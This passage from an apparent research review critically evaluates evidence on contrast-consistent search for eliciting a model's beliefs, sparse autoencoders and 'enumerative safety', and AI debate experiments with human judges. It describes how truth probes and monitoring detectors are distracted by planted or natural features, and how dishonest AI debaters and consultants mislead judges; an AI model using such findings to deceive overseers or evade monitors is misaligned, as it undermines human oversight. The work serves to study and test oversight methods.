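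Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA also tend to give the same answers, and took this as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect. They describe PCA as ignoring consistency entirely, which is not quite right. If a direction gives the same score to a statement and its negation, the difference between the scores is zero, and PCA will not select that direction. It favors directions on which the two texts get large and opposite scores. The contrast pairs therefore build negation into the data before any loss is applied. Emmons's comparison shows that the special loss is largely dispensable, but not that negation is irrelevant.

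*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) compared CCS with random, untrained probes, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. They could beat 50% because the scoring procedure lets the experimenter reverse all of a probe's answers if most are wrong. In a published reply, one of the CCS authors pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still means a fifth as many errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Both points are fair, but random probes are still a better baseline than chance because they benefit from the same scoring procedure as CCS.

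Roger also measured the CCS loss on questions the probe had not seen in training. A probe that ignores its input and always outputs 0.4 gets a loss of [0.4 − 0.6]² + 0.4² = 0.2. The trained probes sometimes had a higher loss because they often rated a statement and its negation as both true or both false, yet they classified most questions correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that CCS succeeds by finding a feature that is consistent under negation. The CCS author accepted the related correction that a figure in the paper showing neatly separated probabilities came from the training data.

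Roger's most important experiment tested how many truth-like features there are. He ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, average accuracy had fallen only slightly. On UnifiedQA, the first round scored 92% and the second 91%. Combinations of these directions often worked as well, so Roger estimated that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, which corresponds to about a million candidates, whereas Burns had hoped it would take one to three bits.

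The CCS author replied that "we definitely weren't claiming to find a uniquely good direction". This is correct, because Burns's post anticipated several truth-like features. The author also asked whether the 20 directions might sort statements in roughly the same way, which would make them one direction for practical purposes. On the questions Roger used, they must have largely agreed, because two probes that are right on 92% and 91% of the same questions can disagree on at most 17% of them. Burns had proposed searching for features whose answers were uncorrelated, but directions at right angles can still give highly correlated answers.

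So neither the 20 directions nor the reply establishes whether there are 20 rival features or only one. Human opinion and the model's own belief would agree on nearly all questions whose answers people know, and Roger's datasets consisted of such questions. Separating the possibilities would require comparing the directions on questions that people commonly get wrong or cannot answer.

Levinstein and Herrmann criticized CCS more directly in 2023. According to Farquhar and colleagues, the two found that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a method identifies truth. If CCS sometimes misses truth on questions people can check, it is hard to trust when they have no way to check.

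The phrase "without supervision" also turned out to mean less than it seems to. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) notes that Burns and colleagues trained CCS only on sets with equal numbers of each correct answer, and reports that unequal numbers can make it perform worse. CCS training uses no labels, but the experimenters needed labels to balance the data, and nobody could do that for questions whose answers no human knows.

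### Whether the narrower claim for CCS is fair

Burns published his disclaimers three months before Roger's experiments and a year before the theorems, so he did not invent them to answer either. He had already said that CCS might find human opinion instead of the model's beliefs, and critics who present this as a discovery should credit him. But he also co-wrote the paper, and its title and abstract invite the stronger reading, so critics who tested that reading were not attacking a straw man.

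The narrower claim is that CCS can often tell right from wrong answers, without being trained on labels, on questions that people can check. This is much less useful than the original claim, because people can label such questions and train an ordinary linear probe, which scored 12.5 points higher. CCS was attractive because it might work where there are no labels. That use depended on Burns's expectation that truth-like features are few, which he never disclaimed. The theorems removed the argument that a low loss is a sign of truth, Roger's experiment raised the possible number of candidate features, and no one has produced the short list that Burns had in mind.

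The disclaimers are therefore good evidence of Burns's honesty, but they do little to defend CCS. The part of the original claim that survives is that some direction related to truth is easy to find in a model's activations if one starts from contrast pairs, a finding that surprised many researchers in 2022. Farquhar and colleagues grant that contrast pairs may remain useful for interpreting models.

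Burns and his co-authors do not appear to have publicly answered the theorems since December 2023, although Burns commented on drafts of the paper. Other researchers' descriptions of CCS do not show that its inventors have narrowed their claim. For example, Schouten and Bloem (2025) modestly describe CCS as a way to test whether models represent "binary features, such as sentence truth", which is compatible with both theorems. They also reformulate its loss so that one can solve for the direction exactly, with similar performance.

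In a poll among themselves, five of the DeepMind paper's six authors put the probability that CCS will not directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy at more than 95%. For the wider family of unsupervised methods that look for consistency, they put it at 70%. The difference is reasonable because the theorems apply only to the CCS loss and might not extend to a method that used other properties of knowledge. The main argument against such methods is that models can represent other people's beliefs in much the same way as their own.

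### Sparse autoencoders and the complete decomposition

Different people made the stronger and weaker claims about SAEs, which makes it easier to wrongly accuse someone of narrowing their claim.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and that the team was moving away from research on them. In the discussion that followed, one participant from the team recalled that researchers initially had very ambitious hopes for SAEs. They wanted to find "unknown unknowns" (problems nobody had thought to look for), represent concepts crisply and, ideally, decompose a model's activations completely.

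The interpretability researcher Sam Marks connected these hopes with "enumerative safety", which he understands as a plan that relies on an exhaustive description of a model that is also highly accurate to its underlying computation. Completeness matters because a complete list can show that something is absent. If inspectors had an accurate entry for every concept in a model and none had to do with deceiving people, they would have some reason to believe that the model was not deceiving them. If a tenth of the concepts were missing, the same search would not reassure them, since deception might be among the missing concepts.

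Some early claims for SAEs did not depend on a complete dictionary. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues hoped to use SAEs for monitoring and steering, which would work with an incomplete dictionary as long as the relevant latents were accurate.

By 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought existing SAEs were clearly far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts, and they were unsure whether such a set exists. They held this view because SAEs had failed at several practical tasks and missed some concepts, and because latents often stayed inactive when their concept was present. SAEs had succeeded mostly in niche or contrived settings. One team member called SAEs "a pretty neat unsupervised technique for making (partial) sense of activations", put them in the same category as clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels, and no longer expected them to find the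 "true representational directions" that a model uses.

This is a large retreat, and the DeepMind team made it openly. Its members had invested heavily in SAEs, yet they named the hope they were giving up and concluded that the field had probably invested too much. So it matters little that they weakened the claim after the bad results. The narrowing would have been evasive if they had called SAEs a clustering tool while still asking for the resources that a complete decomposition would have justified.

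Marks wrote that he had thought "for a while" that exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability might not be worth much more than the vague, approximate kind. He was content to call SAEs a tool for "fancy clustering" that loosely connects the clusters to a model's mechanisms, because he had already been treating them that way. He added a footnote to document his earlier view. If the footnote does show that he held this view earlier, he did not narrow his claim, and the failure of SAEs to decompose a model completely does not contradict his predictions.

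When the DeepMind participant set out the clustering view, Marks replied that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety, and that these people probably did have "a big update to make". This concession makes his reply fair, because without it his own record could have been used to excuse a field in which many had promised more. When readers meet the claim that SAEs were only ever meant for clustering, they can ask which researchers held that view.

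The weaker view does not support enumerative safety, because an approximate grouping of activations cannot show that a dangerous concept is absent. It may support other uses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues see some value in SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He expects more from cases where people already know that a model relies on something it should not, but lack the data to isolate it.

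Marks's view can also be tested, because he argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, even a vague and approximate version should be useful already. His own example was a classifier that relied on gender as a misleading cue. He and his colleagues had corrected it by removing SAE latents, without using any gender labels. Someone later found that deleting certain words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought and said he was now less confident the method would work on harder ones.

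## Checking the objection that a test is artificial

A proponent can accept that a method failed a test but argue that the failure does not matter because the test was artificial. They may mean that the whole setting was a toy, like the game in which Irving and colleagues had a classifier recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, or that the model was realistic but the test data were not, as when researchers add a random word to the end of every film review.

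Readers can check the objection by asking whether the failure persists as the test becomes more realistic. The artificial conditions probably caused the failure if it fades, but probably not if it persists or gets worse.

The strength of the objection also depends on which claim the test was aimed at. Even a contrived test can provide some evidence against a claim about why a method works. If CCS works because its loss picks out truth, a stray word at the end of a review should not affect its results. The same test is much weaker evidence against the claim that CCS is accurate on ordinary data.

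The inventors of CCS do not appear to have made this objection publicly. Farquhar and colleagues raised it against their own experiments and ordered them so that each is less contrived than the one before.

### From random words to ordinary rewording

Farquhar and colleagues used three language models. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also studied, has 11 billion. T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of T5-11B tuned to follow instructions. Each experiment compared a standard prompt with a modified one. The researchers tested CCS, PCA and the clustering algorithm k-means, and ran every method with 50 random seeds. For CCS, the seed changed only the probe's starting weights.

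The first experiment used questions about whether film reviews from the IMDb dataset were positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" after a random half of the questions and "Shed" after the other half, with the same word on both texts of a contrast pair. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods had been accurate with the standard prompt, but with the added words their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this was heavy-handed and that a real dataset is unlikely to contain "such a drastic feature".

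The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The review is followed by Alice's verdict, which the experimenters chose at random, and then by "I think it is" with one of the two labels. CCS, PCA and k-means all predicted Alice's verdict well and the real sentiment badly. This is closer to real text, but since everyone copies Alice, the speaker can be expected to agree with her. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that the probes may not track an opinion, since a feature for whether the two sentiment words match would produce the same result.

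In the third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the question at hand. The task was to choose which of two topics fit a short text from DBpedia, which sorts its texts into fourteen topics. The prompt included three worked examples of how Alice answers. In the modified version, she got the company examples wrong, and the prompt included an explanation that she dislikes capitalism and avoids the word "Company". On the half of the test texts that were about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give, although CCS did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly chose the right topic even for companies.

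This design has a flaw that favours the critics. The text to complete is "Alice says", followed by a choice of topic. When the correct topic is "Company", Alice avoids it, so the accurate way to complete the sentence is with the wrong topic. A probe that perfectly tracked whether the completed sentence was accurate would therefore match Alice's answer, and the experiment would count that as a failure.

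The fourth experiment compared a plain prompt with two natural variations, with nothing planted in any of them, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One variation tells the model to take questions literally and beware of myths. The other presents the same advice as instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with either variation, especially for PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such wording should not matter to a method that detects knowledge. That doesn't quite follow, because advice to avoid myths may change what the model computes about the question as well as what the probe finds. But someone using CCS on questions without known answers would have to choose one of these prompts without being able to check which worked best.

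The results for CCS differed a good deal between models.

| Change to the prompt | Chinchilla | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random last word | Many probes follow the word | Similar on two of three datasets | More resistant, but some probes follow the word |
| Alice's stated opinion | Probes follow Alice | Probes follow Alice | Many probes follow Alice after five mentions of her view |
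| Alice's implied opinion | Almost half of the probes follow Alice on companies | Probes mostly detect company texts, with either prompt | Accurate with either prompt |
| Ordinary rewording | Accuracy changes | Mostly near chance | Less systematic changes |

These results give the objection some support. Alice's stated opinion misled CCS on all three models, but her implied opinion clearly did so on only one. Her implied opinion also hardly affected the accuracy of PCA or k-means. The planted distractions had the least effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, the only model tuned to follow instructions. The DeepMind researchers also tried to show CCS picking up political beliefs, which would have been a more natural example than the planted ones, but they did not succeed.

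A proponent could add that Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 runs, while Burns and colleagues reported only the run with the lowest loss. Choosing by loss might have avoided the probes that followed Alice's implied opinion. But this would work only if those probes had a higher loss than the others, and the theorems about the CCS loss give no reason to expect that.

### How a probe can follow "Banana" and still have a low loss

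Sam Marks suspected that something was wrong with the "Banana" result itself. Both texts of a contrast pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give both the same output. This would give the consistency term its worst possible value, so Marks asked how CCS could have learned such a probe.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, answered that the probe learns an exclusive-or, which is true when either the text ends in "Banana" or the label is "negative", but not both.

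| End of the text | "Banana" detector | Exclusive-or probe |
|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | 1 | 1 |
| "negative. Banana" | 1 | 0 |
| "positive. Shed" | 0 | 0 |
| "negative. Shed" | 0 | 1 |

For a review followed by "Banana", the exclusive-or probe gives 1 to the "positive" text and 0 to the "negative" text. These outputs are consistent and confident, so the loss is zero and the answer is "positive". For a review followed by "Shed", the outputs are 0 and 1, the loss is again zero and the answer is "negative". The probe's answers therefore depend only on the last word, as the first theorem allows.

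Normalisation does not prevent this, because the exclusive-or averages one half in both the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts. A stronger normalisation that removed exclusive-ors would defeat the purpose of CCS, because truth is also an exclusive-or. A text that labels a review is true when either the review is positive or the label is "negative", but not both.

Shah's answer requires Chinchilla's activations to have a direction that represents this odd combination. Marks did not believe that language models would represent combinations they have no use for. He set out to prove Shah wrong in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), where "XOR" is short for exclusive-or.

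Marks took 3,000 true and false statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-13B. One probe had to detect whether a statement began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but didn't do both. He could see no reason for a model to compute this, yet the probe was almost perfect. He got the same result in every variation he tried, including one with "banana" and "shed", and concluded that Rohin was right and he was wrong.

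A control experiment made it unlikely that the combinations exist by chance. After Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe's accuracy was no higher than 75%. A probe can reach 75% without any exclusive-or by checking whether at least one condition holds, which is correct in three of the four cases.

Other researchers found the effect less reliably. One trained a probe on an unnamed internal model to detect the exclusive-or of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Its accuracy was only 75%, though probes for the two separate features exceeded 90%. Another reported that accuracy on Pythia-70M, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. So language models represent some useless combinations of features, but perhaps not all.

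If such combinations are common, it is puzzling that ordinary linear probes work as well as they do. A probe trained to detect truth in statements that all begin with "Alice:" could instead learn the exclusive-or of truth and "Bob:", which gives the same answers on those statements and the opposite answers on Bob's. Marks found that a probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. Shah attributed this to simple features being more salient than combinations, meaning that activations vary more along the directions of simple features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing a toy model. A probe can read both features there, but the largest weight it needs is 4 for the simple feature and about 13 for the exclusive-or. Training procedures usually penalise large weights, so they favour the simple feature.

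This preference helps CCS less, because normalisation leaves the probe only combinations of the label with some property of the question. Truth is one of these combinations, and any other prominent property can supply another. The exchange therefore shows that the "Banana" result has a plausible mechanism, but not how often naturally occurring properties are prominent enough to displace truth.

### More natural data

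In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for the same failures in data closer to real use. Fabien Roger, who had found the 20 directions that worked about equally well, was a co-author. The team tested CCS, PCA and a prompting method that uses a model's own answers as examples. They also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, which learn from labels on an easy task, here comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that they will also work on a hard one. The language models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

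In their first test, the researchers used school maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and asked which solution was more correct. In one version, the prompt mentions a professor's answer, which matches one of the solutions at random. Unlike the Alice prompts, it does not suggest that everyone copies the professor, and the text to complete is about which solution is correct. The accuracy of most methods still fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. Changing the tense moved most of them by less than 2 points.

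The professor's remark did the most harm, although it could easily occur in a real conversation. Odd punctuation, the closest of these changes to "Banana", did little. If artificiality explained the failures, one would expect the odd punctuation to do more harm than the remark.

Two further tests used features that were already in the data. One dataset, LIAR, contains political statements rated for accuracy by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Canavan and colleagues also had a label for each statement's political leaning, which was uncorrelated with its accuracy rating. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that agreed more with the statement's political leaning than with its accuracy. Combinations of many PCA directions agreed more with factual correctness, so the activations contain at least some information about it, although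 an 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are true.

The other dataset, Civil Comments, consists of readers' comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, CCS and most other methods tracked toxicity about as well as, or better than, explicitness.

Canavan and colleagues also tested unbalanced training data. On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did at least as well with only wrong solutions as with a balanced set, but significantly worse with only right ones. The researchers reported this as a surprise. There is a good argument that unbalanced data should ruin CCS. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every text that calls a solution true is false, and every text that calls one false is true. Normalisation removes the average difference between these two groups, so it should also remove the difference between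 true and false texts. The results should make critics more careful about calling imbalance fatal on theoretical grounds alone.

The results were worse on a more realistic task, telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The researchers measured how often a method ranks a safe sequence above a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, as they might be in real monitoring, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which never used those sequences, reached 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

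Imbalance only partly explains the low scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same work, reports that scores were already low with balanced data and attributes this to distracting features such as length. The data also had an artificial shortcut, because more than half of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones included a command written by a weaker model. A detector could have used this shortcut to score higher, so it is a poor explanation for low scores.

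A final test mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. Canavan and colleagues measured what share of the variation in scores came from the maths. That share would be 50% for a method that scored both groups alike, and no unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. They acknowledge that this was their least natural test. CCS mainly separated maths from politics, a difference that might not arise in real use. The prompting method's failure is harder to excuse, because it treated all the politically liberal answers as correct.

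The researchers tried two remedies. One combined up to 256 probes, in the hope that some would track truth even if the most prominent feature did not. The other used labels from the easy task to steer the search away from irrelevant features, for instance by adding an ordinary supervised loss on easy questions to the CCS loss. Some versions helped in some cases. For example, combining PCA directions avoided the political trap in LIAR, but not the similar one in Civil Comments. No method did reliably well on all three kinds of challenge. The researchers also tried cluster-norm, an alternative normalisation meant to deal with such distractions, on the problems that included the professor's remark, but it brought no appreciable improvement.

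### How far the objection survives

The objection that a test is artificial fails as a general defence of CCS. Opinions, political leanings and toxic language are ordinary features of text, and they misled CCS in data with no random words added. The objection would be fair to the "Banana" experiment if that were the only evidence. It would also be fair to the mixture of maths and politics, at least as a test of CCS.

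The strongest remaining version of the objection is about the choice of models. The instruction-tuned model was the hardest to distract in 2023, and Canavan and colleagues studied models that weren't instruction-tuned. A proponent could reasonably ask researchers to repeat the tests with the professor's remark and the political statements on tuned models. The request would be more convincing if the proponent predicted in advance how well CCS would do.

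A proponent can't reasonably demand a fully realistic test. Nobody can measure the accuracy of CCS on the questions it is meant for, because no human knows the answers, so every test of accuracy will differ from the intended use in at least one important way. Anyone who rejects all such tests as artificial makes the method impossible to refute and also gives up any evidence that it works. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures in real use could go unnoticed because nobody knows the right answers.

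### The same objection to positive results

Artificial conditions can produce successes as well as failures. Canavan and colleagues point out that researchers have often evaluated unsupervised methods on data with balanced answers, a clear right answer to every question, and no feature more prominent than truth. They conclude that earlier results may have been too optimistic. Burns and colleagues also got their CCS results from balanced datasets.

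Marks suggests a further reason for doubt. A film review that contains the word "great" is probably positive, so the exclusive-or of "the review contains 'great'" and "the label is 'negative'" is a good guide to whether the label is right. If small models represent many such combinations, CCS could score well on film reviews by using them, even if the model had not judged whether anything is true. Marks offers this only as a possible explanation. But a proponent who dismisses "Banana" and "Shed" because real questions do not end that way should be equally cautious about extending CCS's accuracy on film reviews to questions that no human can answer.

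## Checking the objection that an experiment was set up badly

When debate has failed to help human judges, its proponents have often blamed how the researchers ran the experiment. They might say that the judges had too little time, or that the debaters never answered each other. These objections are about parts of the experiment that somebody could change, unlike the objection that a test is artificial.

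The objection deserves credit if the proponent names the faulty part and predicts the result of fixing it, and if someone then tests that prediction. The proponent takes a risk by doing this, since the method may fail again and they could no longer blame that part. If researchers change four things at once and the method then succeeds, they still don't know which of the four had been at fault.

Experiments on debate with human judges allow an unusually full check of this objection. A group at New York University reported two failed experiments, suggested what might have been wrong with its set-up, and later reported a success. Another team then got a similar result with a different set-up.

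### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. One question asks what showed that a space pilot called Si was humble. The right answer is that he didn't realise people in a bar called the Kudos Room would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

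Fourteen freelance writers read the stories. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and included one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend. The published collection has 2,944 arguments about 112 texts.

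The judges were 194 crowd workers, who could see the story for only 90 seconds. They had either the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, or the story with both the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition.

Judges did best with the quotations and no arguments. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy by type of question. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers also considered the most tempting alternative. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and the arguments.

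The same writers had picked the quotations, half of them in support of wrong answers. So one part of debate, having opponents select the evidence, did help, but the arguments they wrote around it did not. Of 91 workers surveyed, 21 said they ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. Workers who reported reading the quotations were more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

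One obvious objection is that 90 seconds gave judges too little time. Parrish and colleagues agreed that the limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked, but they had tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in pilot rounds and found virtually no difference. Extra time helped most when judges had only the story. In the main experiment, half of the judges who were shown arguments answered within 57 seconds. The researchers acknowledged that even two minutes might be too little, but nothing in their data suggested that time was the main problem.

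Parrish and colleagues had more hope for adding turns to the debate, and suggested that debate might need several turns to help. The writers on the two sides had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in an opponent's case.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) made that change by having new writers read the existing arguments and write counter-arguments. They also hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and gave them five minutes for each judgment. Judges could abstain when unsure. In the comparison condition, judges again saw the story and the quotations without the arguments.

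| Final judgment | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, weak reason to abstain | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations and arguments, weak reason to abstain | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only, strong reason to abstain | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations and arguments, strong reason to abstain | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Leaving abstentions aside, the arguments had no significant effect. Bad writing probably doesn't explain this. When team members rated the arguments about four of the stories, every average was above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments on each side clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The team had made the change it thought most promising and checked that the writers had followed it, but debate still didn't help. The two-turn paper therefore says debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension,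 though it may be for highly technical tasks.

### A third attempt, with several changes at once

Michael and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, returned to the QuALITY questions in 2023. They named three differences from the earlier studies that might explain why debate now seemed to work:

- The judge never saw the story. In the earlier studies, Michael and colleagues suggest, judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention.
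- The debate lasted as long as the judge wanted, so a debater who lied always risked another round of criticism.
- The judge could put questions to the debaters.

The debaters were also more practised. Twelve of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, belonged to the university's debate team.

The 10-point gap in accuracy between debate (84%) and consultancy (74%) came from 154 debates and 96 consultancies and was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Those accuracies correspond to 130 and 71 correct judgments, which gives a rough 95% interval of 0 to 21 points for the difference. This interval may be too narrow because it treats every judgment as independent, while the researchers ran several debates about each story and sometimes more than one about the same question. They also started collecting debates in February but did not develop the consultancy condition until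 June, and the set of debaters changed in the meantime. They partly corrected for these problems and still considered their analysis valid.

With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at producing evidence, revealing about 127 characters of new quotation per round of debate, compared with 362 for the human debaters. It was also less convincing than humans as a consultant defending the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time against GPT-4, but only 60% against a human.

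In an online discussion of the paper, one critic called the result effectively negative. The main difference was barely significant, the researchers hadn't corrected for making several comparisons, and the critic suspected that they would have described any result as promising. The reply was that some of the researchers had already published two failures and said so in the titles. The lead author added that they had cared about the comparison between human debate and human consultancy from the start, and that the sample was small because each debate took about two hours of people's time.

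Their publishing record is a good answer to the suspicion about motives, but it doesn't make the effect larger or more certain. In one respect it makes the statistics look worse, because a group that runs three independent experiments on something with no effect has a 14% chance of getting at least one result below p = 0.05. Choosing the main comparison in advance is a good answer to the complaint about multiple comparisons, if they really did so.

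The discussion also showed how much the result depended on a few judges. A second author argued that more careful judges could raise the accuracy of debate to at least 90%, since he and the lead author had been right in all 36 debates they judged. Without those debates, accuracy would have been about 80%. That figure can't be used to estimate the true difference between debate and consultancy, because it leaves out the two best judges' debates while their consultancies still count. But it shows why the experiment needed repeating with other judges.

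### A repeat that separated some of the changes

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also used QuALITY questions and hid the story from the judges. Their debaters were language models. For the main results, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a preference model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. A checking tool marked a quotation as genuine only if it matched the story exactly. Each debate lasted three rounds, and the whole transcript could be no longer than 900 words.

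The researchers recruited and trained 30 human judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, not for how often they were right. In the final test of 953 judgments, the judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Debate's advantage over consultancy had a p-value of 0.001 when judges only read a finished transcript and 0.048 when they could also question the experts.

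The 10-point difference matches the one Michael and colleagues found, and the evidence for it is stronger. The judgments are again not fully independent, because each judge received a batch of 47 questions. But a second team got the same difference with different judges and debaters, so it is hard to dismiss the 2023 result as luck.

The repeat also helps show which complaints about the failed 2022 experiments were valid. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because questions should let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. The judges' inability to ask questions was probably not why the 2022 experiments failed.

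Debates did not need unlimited length either, because three rounds were enough. The complaint about length is partly right, though. In a third of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, which left no chance for a rebuttal. Fixing the length at three rounds prevents the first mistake. Nobody has shown whether human judges do much better with three rounds than with the two that Parrish and colleagues tried.

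Debate also didn't need practised human debaters. GPT-4-Turbo argued well enough once Khan and colleagues selected its most persuasive arguments. They most often attributed the remaining errors to weak arguments by the honest debater, which had usually chosen poor quotations.

The clearest difference between the two successes and the two failures is that judges in the successes couldn't see the story. The complaint that judges had known too much was therefore the best supported. It was also reasonable, because debate is meant for judges who can't check the facts themselves. The complaints about time and missing counter-arguments did not hold up. Still, no experiment has changed only the judges' access to the story while keeping the debates, the judges and the comparison condition the same.

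### What debate had to beat

The comparison conditions changed along with the set-up. In the table, "no debate" means that judges used whatever information they had other than the arguments, and the last column gives the accuracy of people or models with full access to the story.

| Study | Debate | Consultancy | No debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn, about half the questions | 71.7% | – | 73.3% with 90 seconds of the story and quotations | – |
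| Parrish and colleagues, two turns, weak reason to abstain | 72.2% | – | 74.8% with five minutes and quotations | – |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% | about 50% | 92.5%, estimated |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% | 89%, from another study |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 76% | 54% | 48% | 92.5% |

Proponents can fairly say that debate beats consultancy when the judge can't see the story and the debaters are capable. But Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline. A judge who always trusts the consultant is correct only 50% of the time, and so is a judge who never does. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy as a condition that can induce automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.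 Debate's win therefore shows that an opponent protects judges from a one-sided adviser, but not that debate is better than other sources of help.

The largest gains are in comparisons of debate with no help, where Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 28 points higher with debate. Michael and colleagues did not test judges without help, but they asked judges for a probability before each debate. In 91% of debates, that probability was between 45% and 55%, so 50% is a fair guess at the judges' score without help.

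But this comparison is also easy to win, because judges can know almost nothing about a story they haven't seen, so nearly any true information will help them. Parrish and colleagues' judges had already reached 68% on one set of questions after 90 seconds with the text. Hiding the story brought the experiment closer to the situation debate is meant for, but it also lowered the score debate had to beat. A proponent shouldn't present the 28 points as if debate had passed the test it failed in 2022.

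The gain was small on a stricter measure, even with the story hidden. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with a rule that penalized confident mistakes and subtracted a little for each extra round. A judge who answered 50-50 at the start would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates, slightly better than that baseline, and −1.24 in human consultancies, which was worse.

No experiment shows that debate beats reading the source. Human judges scored 88% with debate, and the 89% for human readers comes from different people answering a broader set of questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that careful readers all got right, so they expect readers to score above 89% on those questions. The comparison is cleaner for model judges, which scored 76% with debate and 92.5% when given the story. Anyone who can read the source should do so, but these results don't count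 against debate where nobody can read or understand it.

### Whether the arguments or the quotations helped

Parrish and colleagues found that quotations helped but arguments did not, and Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern. In a further experiment with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues compared debates containing only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding any prose to the quotations helped the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find them more natural to read.

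Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment were more accurate after debates than after consultancies, even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and consultants revealed 5.8%. Debate therefore doesn't help just by giving judges more of the text. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An honest opponent would have had a strong reason to quote it. The important difference seems to be that an opponent helps choose the evidence. Irving and colleagues' original experiment with handwritten digits also worked this way, since its players revealed pixels and made no arguments.

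The obvious next experiment is to hide the story from human judges and show some of them both debaters' quotations without the arguments. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues included this among their main conditions for human judges. If the arguments add nothing, the successes since 2023 will be evidence for letting opponents choose quotations, which takes less work than a debate and gives a dishonest debater fewer chances to mislead. A proponent who expects the arguments to help could predict now by how much.

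### Questions without a hidden text

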